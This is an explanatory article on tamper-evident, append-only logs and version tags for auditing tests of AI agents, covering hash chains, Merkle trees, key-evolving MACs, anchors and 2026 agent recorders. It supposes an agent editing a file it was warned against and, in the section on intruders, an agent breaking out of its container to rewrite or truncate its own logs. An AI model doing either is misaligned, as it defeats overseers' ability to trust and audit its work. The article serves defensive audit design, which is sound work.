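# Append-only transcript logs and version tags for auditing tests of AI agents

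## What a test run of an AI agent records

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers, government institutes and academic groups test agents by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Companies rely on these scores when deciding whether to release a model, as do customers when deciding whether to use one. But the published result is usually a pass rate, which reduces each run to a pass or a fail, even though a run can be thousands of steps long.

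Anyone who wants to know how an agent passed or failed a test has to check the record of the run. Append-only logs and version tags help make that record trustworthy. Software can add entries to an append-only log, but nobody may change or remove them. A version tag is an identifier, stored with the run, that specifies exactly which code, data, prompts, settings and model produced it.

### One run, from instruction to score

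In an invented example, a code repository (a project's files and their change history) holds a small calendar library. One of the library's tests, which checks that February 2024 has 29 days, fails. A tester wants to know whether an agent can fix the bug, and writes an instruction to make the failing test pass without editing the tests.

The *model* takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The *scaffold* supplies the rest of the agent: the tools, the prompts and the control loop around the model. It sends the model a request containing standing instructions (the system prompt), the tester's instruction and a description of each tool. The model's reply includes a tool call, in this case a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs the command in the *environment*, here a sealed-off container with its own copy of the repository. It adds the call and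 its output to the conversation, then sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model in this set-up keeps nothing between requests, so at step 30 its only information about the run is the text of that step's request.

At step 2 the agent opens the project's README file, which contains a warning that the build script generates `months.py` from a template, so any change belongs in the template. The agent then spends about thirty steps reading code and running the tests, which print thousands of lines each time. At step 31 it edits `months.py` directly. It runs the tests again, they all pass, and it submits its work with a message that it has fixed the bug.

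The *grader* is the program, test suite or judging model that turns a finished run into a score. The grader here follows the rule of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking those that already passed. The grader takes the agent's version of the repository, rebuilds the package and runs the tests. The rebuild overwrites the agent's edit because it regenerates `months.py` from the template, which the agent didn't change. The February test therefore fails, and the run scores zero.

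The *transcript* is the ordered record of a test run: instructions, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and the final submission. The *harness* is all the test software around the model: the scaffold, plus the code that hosts the container, records the run and passes it to the grader. Usage varies. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness", its other name for the scaffold, while *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) uses "harness" for little more than the scaffold. The broad sense is more useful for auditing because a fault anywhere in that software can change the score.

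### Inputs, execution and outputs

What should a complete record of the calendar run contain? Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, picture it as a sandwich. Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. Execution is the loop of model replies, tool calls and results. Outputs are the final submission and the grading of it. They also trace each item to the component that produces it: the benchmark (the set of tasks and their solutions), the scaffold or the model. Applied to the calendar run, with the environment and the model's provider listed separately, the division comes out like this:

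| Part | Item | Where it comes from | In the calendar run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instruction and constraints | Benchmark | Make the test pass; leave the tests alone |
| Inputs | Starting state of the environment | Benchmark | The repository with its bug |
| Inputs | Tools, scaffold prompts, stop conditions | Scaffold | Command line, file editor, step limit |
| Inputs | Model-level system prompt, if any | Model provider | Standing text added to every request |
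| Execution | Replies, reasoning, tool calls | Model | The command to run the tests; the edit at step 31 |
| Execution | Tool results, errors, changed files | Environment, by way of the scaffold | README text; test printouts |
| Outputs | Reason for stopping | Model or scaffold | The agent submitted |
| Outputs | Final submission | Model, by way of its edits | The repository with a changed `months.py` |
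| Outputs | Grader's input, rubric and decision | Benchmark | The files received; build, then test; one failure |

Filling in the input rows means piecing together exactly what the agent saw, which Kirgis and colleagues note can be difficult. The text that reaches the model comes from the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider. The execution record may be enough to show whether an agent did anything impressive along the way, but an auditor checking whether it gamed the test also needs every instruction and constraint it was under.

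The last row belongs in the record even though grading happens after the agent has finished. If the record of the calendar run stopped at the submission, a reader would find a full set of passing tests, a confident closing message and a score of zero. The reader couldn't tell whether the repair was wrong, the harness gave the grader an old copy of the repository, or the grader had a bug. The files the grader received show whether it got the right copy. The rubric shows that the grader used a fresh build, and the grader's decision, kept with the test output, shows that the February test was the one that failed.

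Kirgis and colleagues want all three in the log because grading can introduce errors. A judging model may give different verdicts on the same work, a matching rule may be brittle, and the right answer may change over time. The grader may also check something that nobody told the agent about. Anthropic cites tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tests, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests looked for it in one particular place. The agent's closing message can't stand in for the result either. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the result depends on whether the reservation is in the database.

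### Three records that go by the name of "log"

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) uses "log" for any records that arise from using an AI system. Most people in the field use the word this way, and it covers at least three things. One is the raw traffic, meaning the exact requests sent to the model and the exact responses that came back. Another is the harness's event log, which lists each model call, tool call, error and score in time order. A third is the rendered transcript, which is what people usually read. It is a page that a viewer program assembles from stored messages or events. Judging by the description in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it typically contains the instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their results.

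The institute's open-source test framework, Inspect, shows how much detail each can hold. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the fields in the event log. A model event contains the input messages, the available tools, the settings and the output. A tool event contains the arguments and the result, along with the sizes before and after if the harness shortened it. Events for commands and file operations inside the container keep only 100 lines of input and output, so they would hold only part of the long test printouts from the calendar run. Raw traffic takes up even more room. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps it only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. Testers have to switch on logging for the rest.

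A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long runs exceed it. Scaffolds handle this with compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation before sending it to the model. One method in UK AISI's *Compaction* starts when the conversation fills 90% of the window. By default, it clears old reasoning and then all but the three latest tool results, and keeps the old tool calls. The full message history stays in the harness, and only the model's input changes.

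Suppose the calendar run used this method and the window filled up at step 30. The request sent to the model at step 31 still includes the command that opened the README, but not the README's text. The transcript is rendered from the full history, so it shows the README warning at step 2 and the forbidden edit at step 31, and most readers would conclude that the agent saw the warning and ignored it. The default setting keeps raw copies of only the first few requests and those that are errors, so the raw copy of the step 31 request is gone. The input field of the model event should still show that the text was missing, but nobody could discover this if the harness logged only outputs.

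Whether the model is still partly to blame is arguable. Inspect can warn a model to save important details to a memory file before compaction, if the model has a tool for it, and a careful agent might have reopened the README. Still, poor note-taking is a different finding from disregard of an instruction, and the difference is particularly important in a safety test.

Compaction is common in long runs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent generated 13 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text), launched 79 sub-agents and went through eight compactions. Missing text can also change scores substantially. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, tested its M2 model with and without the model's earlier reasoning in the requests. Without it, M2's score fell from 87 to 64 on Tau², a customer-service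 benchmark, but only from 69.4 to 67.2 on SWE-bench Verified. A transcript of the lower-scoring runs could still look complete, because the model did write the reasoning that was left out of later requests.

With compaction, the transcript contains more than the model saw, but a transcript can also omit parts of the run. In Petri, one model, the auditor, probes another and can roll the conversation back to try a different line. Petri's documentation, *Transcripts*, describes an append-only event log that keeps every turn, but the default way of collecting messages from the log applies the rollbacks and so omits the abandoned turns. An option restores them and marks where the conversation branched. Hagar takes a cautious approach in TRACE, a framework for experiments on agents, by storing both the context the software assembles before each model call and the request it actually sends to the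 provider.

### The auditor's four questions

An auditor who receives the record of a run needs to establish whether the record is complete and unaltered, which software produced it, and whether the behaviour in it came from the model itself.

Most test logs are ordinary files, and a tester may have a good reason to change one. UK AISI gives the example of correcting a score after someone finds a bug in the grader. Inspect's function for this keeps the old score next to the new one, with the editor's name and reason. But that history is stored in the same file it is meant to verify, and Inspect also lets a user load a log, change it in other ways and write it back.

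The usual way to detect a change is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from data. The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. In practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash, so an auditor who has the hash from the day of the run can compute it again and compare. The original hash has to be kept where whoever keeps the log can't change it, since a person who alters a file can also compute a new hash for it. Software can also chain hashes from entry to entry, which protects a log while it is still growing.

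A matching hash does not show whether the harness left anything out of the log. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records of agents' work for JFrog, a software company. They acknowledge that a valid signature does not establish that the record contains every relevant fact or that its claims are true. In the experience of Kirgis and colleagues, missing context is the most common obstacle to analysing logs.

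In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how gaps in a run's record affect the diagnosis of failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step at which each failure became inevitable. An automated diagnosis tool then tried to find that step. It was right in 30% of runs with the full record, 19% without the inputs to each step, and 17% without either the inputs or the description of the system. The fuller record helped, but even with it the tool missed the step in most runs. In an older collection of 184 failures that preserved only the agents' outputs, the researchers judged at least 21% impossible to attribute reliably.

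The auditor needs version tags to establish which software ran. For code, the natural tag is the identifier of a commit, a saved snapshot of a repository in git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. The identifier is a hash that depends on the files and their history, so it always points to the same files, unlike "the latest version", which may refer to different files by next week. For the calendar run, the auditor would want the commits of the library, the scaffold and the grader.

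The model is harder to identify, because it usually runs on the provider's machines and the provider may change which model a name refers to. Hagar therefore records both the model name the experiment requested and the one the provider reported. Kainan and Hershman's log format also has fields for both, but they are optional, and only the harness's name and version are required.

Anthropic describes a test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model working together, so the recorded behaviour may not be due to the model alone. A failure may come from a lack of ability, but UK AISI lists other causes that lower the pass rate in the same way, including a refusal that follows from safety training, trouble with the tools and a bug in the test. Such causes do not seem rare, since Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half the tasks of one airline customer-service benchmark. According to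 Pilditch and colleagues, a readable account of the run is not enough evidence to separate the model's part from the set-up's.

In the calendar case, an auditor with an unaltered, complete and version-tagged record would find that the README text was missing. To learn whether the missing text caused the bad edit, someone would have to rerun step 31 with the text restored, preferably several times, because a model's replies vary. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by letting their diagnosis tool rerun the system from the steps it had flagged as possible causes, and its success rate rose from 30% to 33%.

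## How a log can reveal that it has been altered

A hash computed at the end of a run protects the transcript only from then on. Runs can last for hours, and until the hash exists, anyone with access to the file can rewrite its early entries without leaving a trace. Each entry therefore needs its own protection as it is added to the log.

A laboratory notebook has numbered pages sewn into its binding, and the scientist fills them in order and leaves none blank, so it is hard to remove or replace a page without visible damage. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, pointed out that digital files lack this safeguard, because a change need not leave any mark on the disk. They proposed making each record depend on the records before it. The designs in this section all build on that idea to make a log tamper-evident, which means people can detect later changes even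 if they can't prevent them.

### A chain of hashes

Call the entries of a log x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let H be a hash function such as SHA-256. The software starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros, and computes a new hash for each entry as it arrives:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of data end to end before hashing them. The latest hash is the *head* of the chain. After eight entries, the head is h₈, which depends on x₈ and h₇. Because h₇ depends on x₇ and h₆, and so on back to the start, the 32 bytes of h₈ depend on all the entries and their order.

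Here is the calendar run from the previous section, cut down to eight entries:

| Entry | Content | Hash in the log | Recomputed after a change to entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: make the test pass, leave the tests alone | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ x₁) | Same |
| 2 | Agent opens the README | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ x₂) | Same |
| 3 | README text, with the warning about `months.py` | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ x₃) | Same |
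| 4 | Agent runs the tests; one fails | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ x₄) | Same |
| 5 | Agent edits `months.py` | h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ x₅) | Different, because x₅ differs |
| 6 | Agent runs the tests; all pass | h₆ = H(h₅ ‖ x₆) | Different, because h₅ differs |
| 7 | Agent submits its work | h₇ = H(h₆ ‖ x₇) | Different, because h₆ differs |
| 8 | Grader rebuilds and tests; score zero | h₈ = H(h₇ ‖ x₈) | Different, because h₇ differs |

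Suppose a forger changes entry 5 after the run to show the agent editing the template, as the README required. The transcript would then show a correct repair that scored zero. Most readers would blame the grader, and the tester would have an excuse to change the score to a pass.

If a forger changes only the text of entry 5, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different h₅ from the one in the file. If the forger replaces the stored h₅ too, the mismatch moves to entry 6, because the stored h₆ was computed from the old h₅. Deleting entry 5, or swapping it with entry 6, also causes a mismatch.

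A forger who holds the whole file can still hide the change by recomputing h₆, h₇ and h₈, because H is a public function with no secret in it. A computer can do this easily, even for a transcript with thousands of entries. The result is exactly the file that the harness would have written if the agent had edited the template, so checking its hashes will not expose the change. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the forger deletes entries 7 and 8, the first six still form a valid chain, and the run appears to stop just after all the tests passed.

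As with a single hash, the remedy is to give someone else a copy of a head. If a colleague recorded h₈ when the run ended, they can detect both forgeries, because the rewritten file ends in a different value and the shortened file ends in h₆. If they recorded only h₄, halfway through the run, they can detect neither, because entries 1 to 4 are intact in both files. A copied head protects only the entries up to that point.

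Early heads are still worth sending out because they fix part of the record before anyone knows how the run will end. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that a company that routinely stamps every business document on the day it creates it fixes the contents long before anyone can tell which documents will prove incriminating. Similarly, if a harness sends out heads automatically, a tester who dislikes the result can't change the part of the transcript they cover without being detected.

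However, an auditor can't recover the original text from a head. A mismatch at h₈ shows that the file has changed, but the auditor needs a second copy of the log to learn what it used to contain.

### Heads in other people's hands

Haber and Stornetta designed their scheme for a service that certifies the dates of documents, and they didn't trust the service itself. In the simplest version, customers deposit copies of their documents, which exposes the contents, takes up a lot of storage and relies on the service not to lose anything. Depositing a hash instead solves the privacy and storage problems, and if the service returns a signed and dated receipt, it doesn't have to keep records. But the service could still help a dishonest customer by signing a false date.

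They solved this by linking the receipts. Receipt number n contains the time, the customer's identity and the hash of the customer's document. It also contains the same details from receipt n − 1 and a hash of that receipt's link to its predecessor. When the next request comes in, the service tells customer n who the next customer is. A sceptic can then ask the next customer for their receipt and check that it contains the disputed hash. The sceptic can go on to check later receipts or earlier ones in the same way.

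The service would have to insert a back-dated document among receipts that other customers already hold, and it would need the contents of future requests to post-date one. The only other possible fraud is to fabricate an entire chain, long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), which shows the current hash printed in the *New York Times*. To rewrite its history undetected, Surety would have to alter the copies of the newspaper in libraries and private homes. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the security of such systems depends on one-way hash functions and on the reliable availability of certain hash values. Most of the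 practical difficulty is in keeping those values available.

A time-stamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but the document could be much older. A tester can narrow the range of possible dates for a log by putting a fresh outside value, such as a hash published that morning, in the first entry and having the final head time-stamped when the run ends. The software must then have built the chain between those two times. But a dishonest tester could have run the agent a week earlier and fed the saved steps into the log that afternoon.

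### A tree over the same eight entries

To prove from a chain that entry 5 belongs to a log with head h₈, the log's keeper has to provide h₄ and every entry from 5 onwards. This is fine for an auditor who plans to read the whole transcript anyway. Crosby and Wallach accepted in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that chains are workable when there are few entries or when every auditor already receives all of them. But a developer might keep one log for a hundred thousand runs and want to show a customer only one of them.

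A *Merkle tree* makes this cheap. The software hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the *root*. The root serves as the head of the log. For the eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
               /              \
          N1-4                  N5-8
         /    \                /    \
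      N1-2    N3-4          N5-6    N7-8
      /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
     L1  L2  L3  L4        L5  L6  L7  L8
```

The exact rules here come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) defines the hash of an entry x as L = H(0 ‖ x) and the hash of a pair as N = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). Without the 0 and the 1, a forger could join the two hashes under N5-6 end to end and present the result as a log entry, and the root would still match.

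Suppose an auditor holds the root and the keeper wants to prove that entry 5 is in the log. The keeper sends the entry, its position and three hashes: L6, N7-8 and N1-4. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hashes the entry to get L5, and combines it with L6 to get N5-6.
2. Combines N5-6 with N7-8 to get N5-8.
3. Combines N1-4 with N5-8 to get a root, and compares it with the one on file.

This is an *inclusion proof*. If the keeper had changed "edits `months.py`" to "edits the template", L5 and every hash above it would be different, and in practice nobody can find three other hashes that lead back to the old root. The auditor has checked entry 5 without reading any other entry. An inclusion proof can still reveal what another entry says, though. The proof for entry 7 would contain L8, the hash of the score, and anyone could hash "score zero" and "score one" to see which matches. Adding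 a random string to each entry before hashing it prevents such guesses.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and so one hash to the proof. A million entries need about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and at 32 bytes each that comes to 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach measured the difference on a log of 80 million events. Their tree could prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log with about 3 kilobytes of data, against 800 megabytes for a hash chain. (Their proofs are longer than the 27 hashes one would expect for a log of this size, partly because each also includes the path to the newest entry.)

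An auditor also needs to know that a log has only grown since the last visit. Suppose the auditor recorded the root, H(1 ‖ N1-4 ‖ N5-6), when the log had six entries, before the agent submitted its work. The log now has eight entries and a new root, and the keeper sends N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. The auditor rebuilds the old root from N1-4 and N5-6, then the new root from all three hashes. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions, even if the auditor has never seen them.

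This is a *consistency proof*. If the keeper had altered entry 5 between the two visits, the old and new roots would require different values of N5-6, so no set of hashes would pass both checks. A consistency proof from four entries to eight takes one hash, N5-8, because the auditor already holds N1-4. For a log of n entries, a proof takes at most log₂ n (rounded up) plus one hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

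Crosby and Wallach extended the tree in a way that could be useful for tests of agents. The software can flag certain entries, such as every command that tried to reach the internet, copy the flag to each node above them, and include the flags in the hashes. When an auditor asks for all the flagged entries, the keeper can prove that the list is complete by showing that no branch it left out has a flag. The same technique lets a keeper delete old entries by agreement and prove that it deleted nothing else. The auditor still has to trust the software that set the flags.

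Tamper-evident logging needs little computing power for this purpose. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when it left the signing to other hardware. An agent that waits several seconds for each model reply would produce events far more slowly than this.

### When an intruder takes over the recording machine

Instead of altering an existing file, an intruder could take over the recording machine during a run. In a test of an AI agent, the intruder might be the agent itself. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine that isn't expected to be compromised but might be, and that has only occasional contact with a trusted machine. They wanted the entries recorded before the break-in to stay trustworthy.

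Their method adds a secret key to the chain. A *message authentication code*, or MAC, is a tag that software computes from some data and a key, and nobody without the key can produce the right tag. The recording machine shares a first key, k₁, with the trusted machine. For each entry it computes a tag on the current head of the chain, and then replaces the key:

zᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

As soon as the machine has the new key, it destroys the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so k₆ gives no help in finding k₅. The trusted machine kept k₁ and can compute every later key from it. (The full scheme also encrypts each entry with its own key, so the trusted machine can let someone read a few entries without letting them alter any.)

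Suppose the agent breaks out of its container and takes over the recording machine just after the machine has written entry 5 and destroyed k₅. The agent now has k₆, so it can write whatever it likes from entry 6 on, but it can't change entry 5, because a changed entry needs a new tag under k₅. If the agent breaks in before the machine has destroyed k₅, it can change entry 5 too.

Ten years later, Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, described two attacks on this scheme. In a *truncation attack*, the intruder deletes the latest entries, which are the most likely to contain traces of the break-in. If entries 4 and 5 are deleted, the tags on the first three are still valid, and a trusted machine that has received nothing since the start of the run has no record that the other two existed. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme writes a closing entry when a log ends, so a log without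 one is suspicious. But a harness that crashes also leaves a log without a closing entry, so the auditor would have to find out whether the harness crashed or someone truncated the log.

The other attack exploits a shortcut in checking. Schneier and Kelsey let a reader verify a log by recomputing the chain and asking the trusted machine to check only the last tag, reasoning that the last hash depends on everything before it. But an intruder who holds k₆ can rewrite entry 5, recompute the chain from there and put a valid tag on entry 6. The old tag on entry 5 is now wrong, but the reader has no key to check it, and the last tag passes. The trusted machine detects the change only when it receives the log and checks every tag.

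Ma and Tsudik's design combines each new tag into a single running tag for the whole log and erases the individual ones. To pass off the first three entries as the complete log, the intruder would need the running tag as it stood after entry 3, which no longer exists. But nobody can check one entry without checking them all. Keeping the individual tags as well would make the truncation attack possible again, unless the scheme includes a further safeguard that Ma and Tsudik developed.

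A MAC uses the same key to make and verify a tag, so anyone who can verify the log could also forge it. A *digital signature* instead uses a private key to sign and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key methods to separate writing a log from verifying it, which is far more practical when outsiders need to check test results.

Key replacement does not stop a dishonest tester. The recording machine handles k₁ at the start, so its owner can keep a copy and recompute every key and tag afterwards. Crosby and Wallach treat the recorder as untrustworthy from the first entry, whereas earlier designs treat it as honest until someone breaks into it. They rely on the log's heads promptly reaching outside auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Published test results need this stronger protection because the organisation that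 keeps the log often has an interest in the score. A laboratory that worries about its agent tampering with the recorder could use both methods.

### Two histories for two readers

A keeper can sign each head together with the number of entries and the date. If the keeper later produces a log that conflicts with the signed head, the auditor can prove the conflict to others, because only the keeper could have made the signature. But the keeper can still sign the heads of two conflicting logs.

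In the calendar run, the keeper could maintain two versions of the log that share entries 1 to 4 and then diverge. In one, the agent edits `months.py` and scores zero. In the other, it edits the template and passes. The keeper shows the failure to a government institute and the pass to a customer, each with a properly signed root. Any inclusion proof that either reader asks for will be correct, and so will any consistency proof as the log grows, because each version is a valid log. The institute and the customer can discover this *split history* only by comparing their signed roots. Two different signed roots for eight entries prove that the history was split. If the two logs have different lengths, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the keeper won't be able to provide.

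The two versions of the Certificate Transparency standard differ on how far users must trust a log. The 2013 version, by Laurie and colleagues, claimed that Merkle trees remove the need to trust a log blindly, since anyone who compares roots can efficiently detect a log that shows different things to different people. Its replacement, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, warns that a misbehaving log can get around the auditing by showing people different things, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party. The mathematics is the same in both versions, but the earlier one assumed that readers would compare roots, while the later one describes such comparison, known as *gossip*, as an area of active research and leaves it out of the standard.

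Comparing roots is hard on the web partly because there are so many browsers, and because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user has visited. It should be much easier for tests of agents, because a result may have only a few serious readers, who could email each other the root. The log's keeper could also publish the root somewhere that shows everyone the same value.

Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit a particular head, because the keeper can then safely alter the entries under it. Auditors don't need to check every head, though. If they check one in ten at random, a keeper who tampers under thirty different heads has only about a 4% chance of escaping detection. A keeper who tampers only once has a 90% chance, so random checks are weak protection against a single important alteration.

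### Choosing an anchor

An *anchor* is a hash of the log that the tester gives to a person or system whose copy the log's keeper can't rewrite. The colleague's note of h₈ was an anchor, and so was the hash printed in the *New York Times*. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several kinds of anchor by whom an auditor has to trust, which is the most useful way to choose between them.

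| Anchor | What it holds | Whom the auditor must trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The whole log, or its heads | Whoever has custody of the disk or paper | The custodian loses it, or replaces it with a newly written copy |
| Time-stamping authority | Usually nothing; it returns a signed, dated receipt for a head | The authority, to sign only true dates | The keeper has two versions stamped and produces only one |
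| Public transparency log | The head, in a list open to everyone | The log's operator, unless readers compare roots | The operator shows readers different lists |
| Public blockchain | The head, copied across many computers | No single operator, but the network must keep running and not rewrite its past | Fees or outages delay the anchor, leaving recent entries exposed |

Write-once storage is the only option here that can preserve the entries themselves. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. But an outsider has no particular reason to trust a printout that the tester keeps.

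A stamp from a time-stamping authority proves that a version of the log existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only version. A tester could have two versions of the calendar run stamped on the same afternoon and later discard the less convenient one. A public log or blockchain makes this harder because anyone could see both heads, provided that the auditor knows which account or signing key the tester uses.

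Haber and Stornetta also proposed an anchor with no central party. The document's hash determines which k people from a directory must sign and date it, so the customer can't choose them. If half of the people in the directory would cheat and k is 50, a forger would have to try about 2⁵⁰ (a million billion) versions of the document before finding one whose hash picked only people who would cheat. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a simpler method, in which recording machines periodically write the heads of each other's logs into their own. Two laboratories that don't fully trust each other could do this with almost no extra work, and neither could then rewrite its log without contradicting the other's.

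Most tests of agents don't seem to need an elaborate anchor. If a developer and a government institute are working together, the developer can send the institute each head as it is produced. A public log makes sense when the results are meant for everyone. Bindschaedler and colleagues reserve the blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary, and few tests today involve such parties.

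How often a tester anchors the log matters at least as much as where. Entries newer than the last anchor have no outside protection, so a tester who anchors only at the end of a six-hour run leaves six hours in which the log can be rewritten. Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval as adjustable, with more frequent contact where a break-in is more likely. Delays can also add up. A Certificate Transparency log may take up to a fixed maximum time to add a certificate, and the root it serves to readers may be out of date by up to the same amount. According to Laurie and colleagues' second version, a bad certificate can therefore be in use for twice the maximum delay before anyone can audit it.

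Over the decades that people may need to rely on a log, cryptographers may find a way to break its hash function, which would put every earlier stamp in doubt. Haber and Stornetta propose renewing the stamps by stamping the old certificates with a newer method while the old one is still secure. The current Certificate Transparency standard doesn't let a log change its hash function, and instead requires the operator to freeze the log and start a new one.

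### What correct hashes cannot establish

All of these methods protect entries after the software has written them, but they don't check whether an entry was true. Suppose that in the calendar run the test program crashed, and a bug in the harness recorded the crash at entry 6 as "all tests pass". The chain would protect the false entry, and an auditor would find every hash in order. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which John Kelsey warns that logs of this kind are useless unless the recording machine was behaving honestly when it made the entries.

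A valid chain is also no better than a single hash at revealing events that were never recorded, because the recorder numbers entries as they arrive. If the agent ran a command between entries 4 and 5 and the harness never passed it to the recorder, the numbers still run from 1 to 8 and the hashes still match. A keeper who would be caught deleting an anchored entry can therefore switch the recorder off for a minute without being detected. A tester may also leave whole runs out of the log. To find such gaps, an auditor needs a second source, such as the model provider's count of the requests it received.

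An auditor should not trust entries written after a break-in, even if their hashes are valid. Schneier and Kelsey point out that the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants to the log, and an anchor only preserves what the attacker wrote. Entries from before the first sign of trouble may be unreliable too. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder could wait for hours and then fake the evidence of an attack, so that the entries in between appear to predate the break-in. A tester can reduce this risk by running the recorder on a separate machine that the agent's container cannot reach, and by sending heads out from the start of the run. If an intruder does get in, the auditor still has to work out when it happened, and the log may be the least reliable evidence of that.

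## Tamper-evident recorders for agents, as tested

In 2026 several researchers built hash chains, trees and anchors into recorders for AI agents. The measured overhead is tiny. The detection rates are close to perfect, but mostly because the tests used attacks the designs were bound to catch. Only one of these projects tested for the harder problem of a recorder that leaves something out.

### Agent Flight Recorder

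Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote Agent Flight Recorder as a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each tool call and stores an event with eight fields. For the edit at step 31 of the calendar run, the event might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Calendar run, step 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Edit `months.py` |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic checks ran, their verdicts and the policy version | The rule against editing tests allowed it |
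| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they were shown | Nobody |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The edit, as the container received it |
| Effects | The result, change or error | A changed `months.py` |
| Context provenance | Hashes of retrieved sources, earlier tool outputs used, type of environment | Source files read earlier; test environment |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, tools and packages | Scaffold and file editor |
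| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

None of the eight fields holds the full request sent to the model, so an auditor might still be unable to tell whether the README warning had dropped out of the agent's context.

Agent Flight Recorder converts each event to bytes in a fixed way before hashing it. Two programs can write the same data in JSON, a common text format, with the fields in a different order or a number in a different form, and the hashes will then differ even though nobody has changed the data. The recorder instead uses a strict version of CBOR, a binary format, that allows only one field order and one encoding for each number.

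The content of the event goes into separate storage. The chain contains only a short record with the content's hash, a sequence number, some basic details and the hash of the previous record. After a set number of events, 100 in the main tests, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and links it to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder sends each batch's root, Rₜ, to a public blockchain with a pointer to the previous root, so if someone deletes a whole batch, the next one points to a missing root. The first batch uses a row of zeros in place of a previous root.

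The recorder can also encrypt each event with a separate key. It derives a key for each batch from a master secret, then a key for each event from the batch key. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can check those three against the chain without being able to read the rest. A benchmark's developers could use this to settle a dispute over one run without publishing all their tasks. But anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a subpoena, can read the whole batch.

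### Overhead and detection

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial streams of up to 10,000 tool calls and recorded them in five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. Times are in microseconds (millionths of a second) per event.

| Configuration | Median time | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits detected | Deletions | Reordering | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
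| Plain JSON log | 20.3 | 31 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + eight fields, CBOR | 6.0 | 10 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + hash chain | 48.2 | 77 | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| + Merkle tree | 48.8 | 4,068 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| + blockchain anchor | 47.6 | 30,021 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to what a plain log takes. The paper's abstract gives the addition as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those totals include the plain log's 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. Either time is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds. Every hundredth event takes about 30 milliseconds because the recorder builds the tree and signs the anchor. A finished product could send the anchor in the background.

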